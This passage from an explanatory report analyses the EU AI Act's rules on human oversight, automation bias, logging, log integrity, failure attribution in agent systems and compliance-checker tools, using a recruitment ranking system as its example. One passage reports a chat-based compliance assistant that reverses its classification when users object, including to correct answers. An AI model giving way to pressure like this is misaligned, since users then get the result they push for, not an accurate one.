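Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that assigning this duty to the provider does not match the causes of the bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but tiredness, workload, training and accountability depend on the deployer.

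Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers training and support. This duty can be read to include measures against automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes, but the article does not mention the bias, so a court could disagree. For providers, a notice is arguably not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and the word "effective" would be meaningless if a warning that changes nothing were sufficient.

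The Act mentions only the danger of trusting AI too much, so a provider that takes this danger seriously may design a system that pushes overseers to reject outputs unnecessarily. Those rejections harm the deployer and the people concerned. The professionals in the Commission's experiment already ignored much useful advice, so more suspicion might have made their choices worse.

Proving a breach would be hard. One wrong approval does not prove bias, and recreating the work in an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert testimony, for instance from psychologists who examine the instructions and the time stamps of decisions.

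The right decision may also be unclear. In an example from earlier research, a provider uses the four-fifths rule to define unfairness. An overseer who sees a result below that threshold might still consider the process fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind the overseer to the provider's definition.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that companies have to update their measures. They think testing each oversight arrangement empirically could be the gold standard, but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require this for every high-risk system, given the cost.

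### A test protocol for the ranking system

For the ranking system, a full test would take more than 165 hours of recruiters' time, while the reviews being tested take 100 hours a month. The numbers here and below are illustrative.

1. **Agree on the right answers.** Three experienced recruiters grade past applications against written job criteria, without seeing the system's scores. The testers keep 500 applications on which all three agree. At four minutes per application, the grading takes at least 100 hours in total. This leaves out borderline cases, so hit rates in real work will probably be lower.
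2. **Plant the errors.** In a copy of the system that cannot contact applicants, the testers make 100 outputs wrong and leave 400 correct, matching the 20% error rate of the review queue. They include small errors as well as large ones, because the experts in *EduPanel* caught 29% of the smallest and 55% of the largest. Some errors should disadvantage older applicants or those with foreign qualifications. Others should be omissions, such as a licence that the system failed to extract. In Litvak's *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), a test of AI tools on 100 errors planted in psychology papers, the seven errors that every tool missed were all omissions.
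3. **Keep the workload realistic.** Ten recruiters each review 50 applications during normal shifts, with the usual screen, targets and interruptions. At four minutes each, this takes about 33 hours in total. The recruiters know that some batches are tests, but not which ones.
4. **Add a baseline without the tool.** Each application also goes to a different recruiter who does not see the system's score, which takes another 33 hours.
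5. **Report both kinds of mistake.** The results include hits, false alarms, sensitivity, criterion and time per case, with intervals. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the best tool's 71 catches do not show how much correct material it would also have flagged.

If the recruiters who see the score catch 70 of the 100 planted errors, and those who do not see it judge 85 of the same applications correctly, then seeing a wrong score lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points (95% interval roughly 4 to 26). This difference is a direct estimate of automation bias in that workplace, and it would be hard to reconstruct after a complaint.

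How recruiters handle the 400 correct scores matters as much as how they handle the 100 wrong ones. If they correct 70 of the wrong scores but accept only 320 of the correct ones, they reach the right result in 390 of the 500 cases, 10 fewer than the system alone. The employer should decide before the test how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a correct score. Otherwise, it can choose whichever comparison looks better.

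The provider can run this test before selling the system, but the results will cover only the provider's own test reviewers, so each employer would need to run at least a smaller version with its own staff. Green recommends a similar sequence, starting with laypeople in a laboratory, then practitioners, and then monitoring in real use.

After deployment, the employer could repeat the test every three months with 25 new errors. One round has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, which is enough to detect a large drop in performance but not a gradual decline. Combining the results of four rounds brings the margin back to nine points. If the model, the screen or the review team changes, the employer would need to run the full test again, because the old result applies to a different combination of people and software.

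Between tests, a second recruiter can review a random sample of live applications without seeing the score or the first decision. The employer should share the results with its reviewers. Professionals in the Commission's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The employer should also compare the time recruiters spend per case in the test and in ordinary work. If they spent four minutes on each application in the test but spend 90 seconds in an ordinary week, the hit rate from the test no longer applies.

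## Logging tools: what they record and how the records are checked

To find out why an applicant ranked low or how long recruiters spend on each case, an investigator needs a record of what the system and its overseers did. Logging software creates this record by automatically writing a time-stamped entry whenever a defined event occurs in or around the AI system.

### What Articles 12 and 19 require

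Article 12 requires a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must be able to record events relevant to three purposes. The right-hand column shows how the provider of the ranking system might interpret them.

| Purpose | Events the ranking system could log |
| --- | --- |
| Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification | Unreadable CVs, applications unlike the training data, a new model version, a changed shortlist rule |
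| The provider's monitoring after sale | Scores, overrides and the reasons for them, later interview results |
| The deployer's monitoring during use | Alerts, waiting times in the review queue, missed reviews, stops |

A substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The log has to show that the model version changed, but it doesn't have to show whether the change counts as a substantial modification.

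For remote biometric identification, the log must contain at least:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

This minimum leaves out searches that found no match. Operators therefore do not have to keep images of every passer-by, but nobody can use such a log to calculate how often the system failed to recognise someone it should have.

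Logs from other high-risk systems have no required minimum content. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that all three purposes concern the system as a whole, so a provider can serve them and still be unable to tell which component determined a contested decision. The Commission's request for a logging standard does not fill the gap, because it refers drafters to the article itself, asking for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12".

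Providers and deployers must each keep logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. If the software company hosts the ranking model, it may hold the scores while the employer holds the record of what recruiters did with them. An authority can demand the provider's logs under Article 21, but it would get only part of the record unless the two companies have agreed who keeps what.

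Technical documentation must be kept for ten years, much longer than logs, and vendors sometimes confuse the two periods. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, the manual of a tool that assembles logs for auditors, says that logs of high-risk systems must be kept for ten years. An employer that received 10,000 applications a month and followed the manual would accumulate records on 1.2 million applications over that time, and the Act may not require it to keep most of them.

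### The draft standards

The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Its examples include changes in inputs, prediction accuracy, data quality and security status. Under this definition, an expected review that nobody carried out is also an event. If hiring software released 50 rejections because no recruiter opened them in time, a log limited to completed reviews would not show this.

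The public part of the draft requires the provider to determine how much traceability its system needs, based on the system's purpose and the hazardous situations the provider has identified. It does not prescribe one list of events for all systems. The table of contents lists separate clauses on events that help to analyse hazardous situations, signs of a substantial modification, monitoring by the provider and the deployer, and continual reassessment of which events to log.

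The draft explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how the system was functioning, in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet this definition by showing that the approved model ran normally on 3 March, without showing why a rejected applicant scored 71.

The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrotechnical association, lists the draft's three kinds of trigger for a log entry: routine operation, automated monitoring, and interventions by users or operators. Entries should contain error codes, their severity and context, what the system did to recover, time stamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. The draft covers secure storage, backups and rules on who may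 read, write or delete entries. It includes a sample data structure but does not require a fixed format.

According to VDE's summary, the required information is mostly about errors. Such information helps detect crashes more than bad rankings, because a model that ranks a good applicant 3,000th produces no error code. The provider has to identify such cases through its risk management. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* states that organisations are meant to use the standard together with their risk management.

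Neither document is final. National bodies voted on the international draft until 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final draft stage, but DIN still listed it as a project in November. The European draft went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and Mahale gives 20 August as the closing date. A standards catalogue lists its publication date as 30 May 2027, six months before the Annex III rules apply. The European draft makes parts of the international one mandatory, so a provider that wants the presumption of conformity will probably need to follow both.

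### Following one application through the software

Instrumentation is the code that writes log entries. Some libraries add it automatically to common operations, such as calls to a language model. Developers have to write the rest themselves, for instance where the ranking system compares a score with the cut-off.

The entries also need a shared identifier. Tracing software gives each request a trace ID and passes it from program to program. Every step, called a span, records its own ID and the ID of the step that started it. A trace usually ends within seconds, but a recruiter may open the case a month later. The ranking system therefore also needs an application ID that every program uses, including the employer's own programs.

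A record of one application might look like this (all details are invented, and the year is 2028):

| Time | Event | Recorded data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 March, 09:14:02 | Application received | Application A-20418, vacancy V-311, reference to the stored CV |
| 3 March, 09:14:03 | Facts extracted | Extraction program 2.3; experience: 4 years |
| 3 March, 09:14:03 | Score produced | Score 71; model 4.2; settings 17; training data 2027-11 |
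| 1 April, 06:00:10 | Shortlist drawn up | Cut-off 78; applicant below it; random selection for review |
| 3 April, 10:31:40 | Case opened | Reviewer R-07; score and feature attribution on screen |
| 3 April, 10:35:22 | Score overridden | Applicant added to shortlist; reason: job on page 2 of CV missing |
| 4 April, 08:00:00 | Invitation sent | Message template 5 |

An investigator can see from this record that the model received four years of experience as input and that the recruiter found a job the extraction program had missed. If the log contained only the score and the override, the recruiter would seem to have disagreed with the model's scoring, and the provider might retrain the model even though the error was in the extraction program.

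The version numbers are useful only if somebody keeps the corresponding model, settings and data. The engineering guide *Record-keeping* therefore lists data versioning, a unique ID for each training run, and logs of the live system as tools for Article 12. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* says to verify version control, the lineage of models and data sets, and deletion policies.

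At seven entries per application, the employer's system would record 70,000 entries a month, or 420,000 in six months. If each entry takes up 2 kilobytes (an illustrative figure), the six-month log would be about 840 megabytes, which would fit on a phone. Storage costs are not a good reason for a system of this size to record less.

### What common tools leave out

Many companies already use software that records some of these events for other purposes. Data scientists use MLflow, an experiment tracker, to compare training runs. Langfuse traces applications built on language models so that developers can find faults and control costs. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting such data, and its conventions for generative AI give common names to fields such as the model and the number of tokens. Security logs record who used a computer system and what they changed.

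| Tool | Typical content by default | What the ranking system's log would lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLflow | Settings, metrics, code version and model files of training runs | Live scores, the shortlist rule, everything recruiters do |
| Langfuse | Prompts, replies, model name, timing and cost of instrumented calls | Training data version, the shortlist rule, overrides made in another program |
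| OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI | Model name, timing and token counts | The text of prompts and replies, the shortlist rule, recruiters' actions |
| Security logs | Logins, file access, changes of permissions | Scores, model version, reasons for decisions |

Developers can close most of these gaps. MLflow can also trace live applications, Langfuse accepts human ratings, and OpenTelemetry lets developers add their own fields and turn on text recording. But someone has to set these up deliberately, and a sales demonstration of any of these tools would show a full screen of data even if no one had.

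All four tools leave out most of what the overseer does. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and errors is insufficient when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording changes of authority, the system's declared and actual roles, oversight checkpoints, attempts to correct misunderstandings, and who was responsible for the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline chatbot gave a customer wrong information. They show what the additional entries could reveal, but not that Article 12 requires all of them. The case for logging human reviews is stronger because Article 12 expressly covers the deployer's monitoring and the international draft treats human interventions as a trigger for logging.

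Employers may also lack the records needed to interpret log entries. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that teams often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It recommends documenting the named reviewer, that person's authority, what triggers an intervention and how cases move up to a superior. A log entry naming "Reviewer R-07" is weak evidence of oversight if nobody can establish who that was and whether they had permission to override the score.

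Debugging tools also allow some records to be lost. A developer looking for slow requests can keep one trace in ten and lose nothing important, but an employer that used the same setting for 10,000 monthly job applications would have no trace of 9,000 of them. OpenTelemetry's standard batch processor discards new entries when its queue is full, so gaps are most likely when the system is overloaded and more likely to fail.

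### Hash chains and what they can prove

A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can quietly change it. Many logging tools therefore use a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and even a small change in the text gives a different code. Each entry's hash covers the new event and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here *eₙ* is the new event, *hₙ₋₁* is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and *H* is the hash function. A toy function that shows the effect starts with a hash of zero. For each event, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new score and keeps the last two digits.

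| Original score | Hash | Score after tampering | Recalculated hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 71 | 71 | 61 | 61 |
| 45 | 42 | 45 | 72 |
| 80 | 74 | 80 | 84 |

Changing the first score from 71 to 61 changes every later hash. Real software uses a hash function such as SHA-256, where it is practically impossible to find two texts with the same hash.

If the person who altered the score left the old hashes in place, a simple check would expose the change. But someone with full control of the log can recalculate all the hashes, and the new chain of 61, 72 and 84 is internally consistent. Only someone who kept the original final hash, 74, can tell that the chain was replaced. Deleting the last entry is even easier, because the remaining chain of 71 and 42 is still valid.

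The latest hash therefore has to be stored where the log's keeper cannot change it. The software company could send it every night to the employer or to an independent time-stamping service. Entries made since the hash was last sent remain unprotected, so sending it more often leaves fewer entries exposed. The independent service is preferable to the employer, because after a discrimination complaint both companies may want the same entry deleted. *Right to History* (2026) proposes verifiable logs for agents that run on people's own computers. These users keep their own logs, so an outside copy of the hash is even more important if the log is to convince anyone else.

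A hash chain cannot reveal events that the software never recorded or entries that were false from the start. If a recruiter opens a case, leaves the desk and approves it four minutes later, the log will suggest a four-minute review, and the chain will preserve that misleading record.

An accurate, unaltered log can also fail to answer a legal question, such as whether a person could have intervened. Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that to answer yes-or-no questions like this about particular events, a record must label the events with the relevant legal category and include the relation between them on which the answer depends. Suppose the ranking system sent a rejection at 08:00. An ordinary log shows the message, but not whether any recruiter had both the authority and the time to stop it. The employer would also have to record who had that authority and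 when the rejection entered the queue.

Janssen plans to test this with three panels of experts, who will answer the same questions from an action log, a log that also shows how data flowed, or a fully labelled record. There are no results yet. The central claim is close to self-evident, since nobody can read a fact from a log that lacks it, but it usefully suggests that, before choosing which events to record, the provider should write down the questions an investigator might ask.

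### Testing a log

| Test | Procedure | Good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event coverage | Trigger every listed event in a test copy; compare live entries with an independent count | Every event appears with the right time and identifier |
| Replay | Run a stored application through the stored model and settings | The same score, within a stated tolerance |
| Integrity | Alter an entry in a copy of the log, remove one from the middle and cut off the end | The checking program reports all three |
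| Retention | Follow dated test entries in the main store and in backups | They last for the required period and then disappear |
| Access | Ask for one applicant's history; try to read and delete entries from an unauthorised account | A complete history in reasonable time; refusals that are themselves in the log |

For event coverage, a complete count is better than a sample. If testers check a sample of 300 applications and find a full record for each, up to about 1% of all records could still be incomplete (with 95% confidence), or 100 of the 10,000 applications received each month. A computer can compare the employer's full applicant database with the log in seconds. If the log has scores for only 9,962 of the 10,000 applications, the testers should find out whether the missing 38 have something in common, such as arriving in the same busy hour or being in a file format that crashes the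 extraction program.

Retention settings often delete log entries too early. Six months can last 184 days, as from 1 March to 1 September, so a setting of 180 days is too short. The event history in CloudTrail, Amazon's log of administrative actions in its cloud, goes back only 90 days unless the customer arranges longer storage. The retention period should also run from the last event in the case. If the software instead deletes each entry six months after writing it, the score in the sample record disappears on 3 September but the invitation remains until 4 October, so for a month the employer has a record of the outcome but not of its basis.

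#### Replaying a past decision

Replay is the most demanding of these tests because it needs the exact input the model received and the same model, settings and software libraries. In the sample case, the provider would first rerun the application unchanged and expect a score of 71. It could then correct the years of experience from four to six. A new score of 79 would confirm that the missed job kept the applicant below the cut-off of 78.

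With a model made of decision trees, an unchanged replay should give the same score apart from rounding, but a large language model may give a different score each time. Mahale notes that fixing the random seed (the number that determines the software's random choices) does not always prevent this, because the result can depend on how the server groups requests for processing. If the model belongs to another company, that company may have withdrawn the version originally used. Mahale's proposed protocol measures how often unchanged replays reproduce the original action, and excludes from its results any effect smaller than the variation between those replays.

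In an agent, replay can also help to find the step that caused an outcome, but the result depends on what the log contains. Mahale shows this with an artificial system of four steps. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1. A later action copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the result is the average of the two. The other two steps have no influence. In the original run, both values were 1, so the result was 1. Mahale then repeated one step at a time and calculated the average change in the result:

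| Repeated step | Later steps make new random choices | Later steps reuse the original random choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant step before the retrieval | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Irrelevant step before the action | −0.05 | 0 |
| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When steps are rerun with new random choices, an irrelevant step looks exactly as important as the retrieval, because repeating it makes everything after it run again. Reusing the original choices distinguishes the two, but this is possible only if the log contains those choices. Even then, a score of zero does not prove that a step was harmless, because in about one run in ten the action reverses the retrieved value, the two effects cancel out, and the retrieval also scores zero.

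Mahale also applied a published rule that looks for the step at which the outcome became inevitable. The rule chose the action step in all 60 runs, but when random choices were reused, the retrieval step had the largest effect in 52 of them. Both answers are reasonable, because the step that made the outcome inevitable need not be the one where the difference originated. A provider that reports the cause of a failure should say which of these it means. All of these results come from an invented system, and Mahale has not yet run the planned experiment on a real one.

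### Whether investigators can find the cause of a failure

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the content of a log matters. They ran three agent systems on research questions and software repairs and collected 220 failed runs. Experts identified the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Chen and colleagues then gave the logs to a language-model agent, which could search them, and removed parts of the information:

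| Content of the log | Correct component | Correct step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the system and its settings | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The main result is that the investigating agent missed the decisive step in 70% of cases, even with a complete log. Inputs made the greatest difference to finding that step, so a log of outputs alone is a poor basis for an investigation. A log that follows OpenTelemetry's default conventions would be even less useful, because it leaves out the text of both prompts and replies.

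These figures apply when the investigator knew the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy fell to 59% for the component and 26% for the step. Hiring is closer to this second case, because nobody knows for certain how an applicant should have ranked. The language models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

Being able to run the system again helped only slightly. It raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the step was identified correctly in six more of the 220 failures. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 10% improvement, which is the relative gain.

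Human investigators also disagree. In the first round, the experts' agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) adds that tracing long logs by hand is prohibitively expensive and prone to inconsistency, and that identifying the decisive step may require substantial expertise in the field.

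Some of the ambiguity comes from how a cause is defined. Chen and colleagues define it as the last point at which the system could still have recovered. If one component makes a mistake and a second component that should catch it doesn't, they attribute the failure to the second. Applying this rule to the ranking system would put the blame on the recruiter who approved a wrong score, not on the extraction program that missed a job. Software that used the rule would build in the result Green criticises, in which the human overseer takes the blame for a flawed system. An employer that uses automatic failure analysis should therefore ask for both the first error and the last missed chance to correct it.

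Other studies confirm that identifying the exact step that caused a failure is harder than identifying the agent responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can choose the wrong step and still be scored as correct on the agent, because one agent acts many times in a run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found much lower accuracy for steps than for agents with every method it compared. A vendor that advertises only agent accuracy is therefore reporting results on the easier task.

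Zhu (2026) reports in *StepFinder* that redundant and noisy log entries make it harder for language models to find the cause of an error. Zhu's method converts the log into a compact sequence and then calculates an error score for each step. It found the right step more often than methods based on language models and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. This is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, because a company can record the inputs in full and filter them when somebody needs to read the log.

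Filtering does not help if the entries for a decision are in different logs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that in multi-agent systems no single log contains the whole decision. For example, a recruitment agent that uses one company's language model, another's CV parser and the employer's calendar leaves records with both companies and the employer. If those records lack a shared identifier, it may be impossible to add one afterwards.

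### Privacy and the complaint that comes too late

The log entries that help investigators most, such as the full text of a CV, are also the most sensitive. Under the GDPR, companies may collect only the personal data they need and keep it no longer than necessary. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, a post on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, calls the AI Act's six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company can justify keeping logs for those six months by its legal duty to do so, but it needs a separate justification to keep them longer. An applicant's request for erasure will probably not override that duty, since the GDPR makes an exception for data that the law requires a company to keep.

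Deletion also conflicts with hash chains, because removing an entry breaks the chain. One solution is to encrypt each applicant's entries with a separate key and calculate the hashes from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the company destroys the key, which makes the entries unreadable but leaves the chain valid. Replacing personal data with a hash is not enough. For example, a whole-number score from 0 to 100 has only 101 possible values, so anyone who knows the format can hash each one and compare the results.

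The logs also contain data about recruiters. Time stamps that show how long each review took can reveal that recruiters don't have time to read the applications, but managers can also use them to rank recruiters by speed. *Accountability Capture* (2025) argues that record-keeping can have negative effects that organisations need to reduce. For example, some recruiters who know that short reviews attract attention may leave cases open longer without reading more, which makes the log less informative. The employer could restrict access to individual times and give managers only team averages.

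A complaint may arrive after the logs have been deleted. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant on 4 April 2028 and deletes the record on 4 October, as the Act permits if six months suits the system's purpose. In January 2029, a newspaper reports that the ranking system scores older people lower, and the applicant, who is 58, complains. In France, people have five years from the discovery of discrimination to sue for damages. Under Directive 2000/78/EC, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. That will be difficult without the score, the model version or the recruiter's decision, so early deletion can harm the employer as well as the applicant.

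The draft European standard may require longer retention in such cases. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, logs must cover the period until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Losing a job to another applicant is arguably irreversible, and discrimination against a group may take years to discover. The provider would then have to reconcile an open-ended period with the GDPR's limit on storage, and the public part of the draft contains no guidance on how to do this.

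As a reasonable compromise, the employer could delete CVs and extracted facts after a fixed time but keep pseudonymised scores, versions and decisions until the deadline for legal claims. It also needs a way to suspend deletion as soon as a complaint or serious incident arises. Article 73(6) requires providers to investigate serious incidents and, until they have informed the authorities, forbids them to alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The article does not mention routine deletion of logs, but automatically deleting evidence needed for that evaluation would defeat its purpose.

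The provider can also keep every version of the model, the extraction program and the settings, along with each month's cut-off. Cut-offs and settings contain no personal data, and the model often contains little. If the applicant still has the CV, the provider can run it through the version in use in March 2028 and compare the score with that month's cut-off. This would show how the system probably treated the application, but not whether a recruiter opened it.

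## Compliance checkers and governance platforms

Compliance checkers help a provider work out which of the Act's duties apply to its system and check that it has met them. The provider has to know its duties before it can decide what to log or how people will oversee the system, and it has to complete the check before selling the system. Governance platforms keep an inventory of an organisation's AI systems, with the open tasks and evidence for each one.

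### How answers become a legal result

Most checkers are questionnaires. A branching questionnaire selects each question based on the earlier answers, following the conditions in the Act. For the company that sells the ranking system, the path might look like this:

1. Does the software meet the Act's definition of an AI system? Yes.
2. Will the company sell it in the EU under its own name? Yes, so the company is the provider.
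3. Does it involve a prohibited practice? No.
4. Does it serve a purpose listed in Annex III? Yes, recruitment.
5. Does it profile people? Yes, so the exemption in Article 6(3) is not available.

The result is "high-risk, provider", with a list of articles. The rules are fixed, so the same answers always give the same result, but the person filling in the form must make the difficult legal judgements. An employee who thinks that scoring applicants isn't profiling because recruiters make the final decision will answer "no" to question 5. The questionnaire may then go on to the exemption, and the company could wrongly conclude that Articles 9 to 15 do not apply.

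The European Commission offers a free checker of this type. The law firm ZwillGen tested it in *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025) and found that users had to identify their own role and decide whether they had a general-purpose model or a system built on one. In the firm's experience, clients need the most help with these questions. Users also had to tick all five parts of the Act's definition for their software to count as an AI system. Someone unsure how much autonomy is enough could leave one box empty, and the checker would then treat their software as outside the Act.

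Fixed questionnaires contain the same questions for everyone, and some turn the answers into a score. For example, a provider that answers "yes" to 18 of 20 equally weighted questions would score 90%, even if its system has no automatic logs and no way to be stopped.

Chat assistants let users describe a system in their own words and ask follow-up questions. They rely mostly on a language model, so the result can depend on which model is used and how the user words the description. Some assistants mostly follow a script, even though they appear to allow free conversation.

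Document analysers need more preparation. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) describes two open-source examples. AI Compliance Verifier converts the Act into a network of linked concepts, derives checklists from it and looks for missing items in a model's documentation. COMPL-AI links a language model's benchmark results to articles of the Act, so its scores depend on the model's behaviour as well as what the provider has written.

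### Commercial platforms and their claims

A large organisation may use dozens of AI systems, each with its own duties, deadlines and responsible staff. *PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared ten commercial governance platforms. All ten kept an inventory of AI systems, typically with each system's purpose, owner, data sources and status. Nine offered risk assessments and eight offered automated tests of models. Seven offered assessments against particular laws or standards, and six of those named the EU AI Act.

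Some platforms, such as Credo AI and VerifyWise, carry out these assessments with a separate questionnaire for each law and store the answers with the system's entry in the inventory. Others, including OneTrust and Vanta, connect to an organisation's software and check code or settings automatically, which works only once there is code or a configuration to scan. Published prices ranged from $799 a month for VerifyWise, covering five uses of AI and two legal or technical frameworks, to $170,000 a year for Collibra. Three vendors published no price. Yang and colleagues compiled this comparison from the features vendors say they support, without testing the platforms, and used it to argue for their own cheaper tool.

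A platform can show that a task has no owner or that a document is overdue, which a spreadsheet often fails to do. It is less useful for judging the evidence. If the employer in the example attaches a training certificate for each recruiter to a task called "assign competent overseers", the platform can mark the task complete whether or not the recruiters catch errors.

Some vendors claim that their products do more than organise paperwork. The OECD runs a public catalogue of AI tools in which vendors describe their own products. In the entry *Enzai EU AI Act Compliance Framework*, Enzai wrote that a completed conformity assessment "acts as proof of their compliance with the EU AI Act". In the *TrustWorks* entry, TrustWorks wrote that customers can "meet all the reporting compliance requirements" with its templates. The OECD states that it has not vetted or endorsed the entries in its catalogue,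 and neither of these two entries lists any use cases.

Enzai's claim has some basis, because the provider of a recruitment system carries out its own conformity assessment and can use software to guide and record it. But the record proves only that the provider completed the procedure and reached a favourable conclusion. An authority could still find that the system's logs omit important events. A completed questionnaire does not give a presumption of conformity.

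### The study of 12 checkers

Tao and colleagues did the first systematic study of checkers for the Act. They searched Google, GitHub, LinkedIn and OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, as a software developer might, and found 45 tools, which they inspected in September 2025. They selected 12 that were open to the public, performed an assessment, had a noticeable audience and used the final text of the Act instead of a draft. Six came from companies, two from non-profit organisations, two from academic groups, one from the European Commission and one from an individual. The most visited had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

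Six of the 12 were branching questionnaires, two were fixed questionnaires, two were chat assistants and two were technical tools that analyse documents or test results. Two researchers recorded which of 18 selected articles each of the 12 covered.

| Subject | Articles | Checkers covering each article, of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices; high-risk classification | 5, 6 | 10 |
| Transparency towards the public, for example by chatbots | 50 | 9 |
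| List of provider duties | 16 | 6 |
| Risk management; data; technical documentation; information for deployers; human oversight | 9, 10, 11, 13, 14 | 5 |
| Logging; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 12, 15 | 4 |
| Deployer duties | 26 | 5 |
| Assessment of the impact on fundamental rights; registration | 27, 49 | 3 |

None of the six branching questionnaires covered any of Articles 9 to 15. The company in the example could use them to find out that its ranking system was high-risk, but not to assess the system's data, logs or oversight. Tao and colleagues explain that a few questions can be enough to classify a system, while the later articles require evidence about data sets, procedures and controls.

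Even the low figures for these articles may overstate coverage. The four checkers that covered logging were one fixed questionnaire, one document analyser and both chat assistants, and the assistants' coverage may depend on how the user words the prompt. The 18 articles do not include Article 86, so the study does not show whether any checker would warn the employer that rejected applicants may demand an explanation.

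#### What the reports contained

To compare the tools' output, Tao and colleagues wrote six scenarios:

- an employer that uses software to recognise workers' emotions, which the Act prohibits
- a provider of high-risk software that screens CVs
- an online shop with a customer service chatbot
- a provider of a general-purpose AI model
- an organisation that uses a spam filter
- a developer of a model used only for research

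Entering each scenario into the eight questionnaire tools produced 48 reports. Their average length ranged from 46 words for one checker to 1,023 for another. All eight checkers gave a risk level and some duties, but only four determined whether the user was a provider or a deployer. Without that distinction, the software company and the employer in the example could receive the same list of duties, although many would apply to only one of them.

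On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging, which is wording such as "may" that makes a statement uncertain or conditional. Averages for individual checkers ranged from 34% to 92%. Of the six scenarios, CV screening had the lowest average, at 49%, perhaps because the Act explicitly names recruitment as a high-risk use.

These percentages are a rough guide to how useful a report is. The researchers' program looked for 213 cues, including conjunctions, so it could count a precise statement of a conditional duty as hedged. The checker with the 92% average produced reports of about three sentences, so a single word can change the result by 30 percentage points. Some caution is also correct, because a checker does not know all the facts. Tao and colleagues object mainly to reports that leave the uncertainty unexplained. A better report would state its current conclusion, the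 missing fact and how the conclusion would change once the user supplied that fact.

The reports also contained few practical steps. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 52 gave an instruction. Most of the others stated a legal duty without explaining how to meet it. For example, "You must keep logs" is useful to a company that did not know about the duty, but it does not help an engineer decide which events to log.

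#### Unstable and badly worded checks

EU AI Act Insight, a custom version of ChatGPT, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when given the same prompt on GPT-5. A company that had saved the first answer would have no way of knowing that the tool's answer had changed with a model update.

In another conversation, the assistant first classified a system as prohibited, then changed this to high-risk when the user rightly objected. However, users can also object to correct answers they dislike, and Tao and colleagues warn that people may keep pushing until they get a more favourable result.

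Poorly worded questions can lead a compliance checker to misclassify a system. One checker classified a system as prohibited as soon as the user selected "real-time biometric identification", although the Act's ban concerns its use in public places for law enforcement. Another checker's question included these conditions. A private company using the first checker would have had to give a legally inaccurate answer to continue. None of the 12 tools explicitly checked for contradictory or implausible answers.

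Tao and colleagues caution that they did not determine the legally correct result for every output, because that depends on detailed facts and exceptions. The study is therefore good evidence of what the checkers leave out, but it does not give an error rate for their classifications. It covers only free services, and a vendor's paid consultants may go further.

Checkers must also keep up with changes in the law. The study itself gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of the remaining duties, but the July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. A company can test whether a checker is up to date by asking it when Articles 10 to 14 will apply to a recruitment system. The correct answer is 2 December 2027.

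### Finding gaps in an organisation's answers

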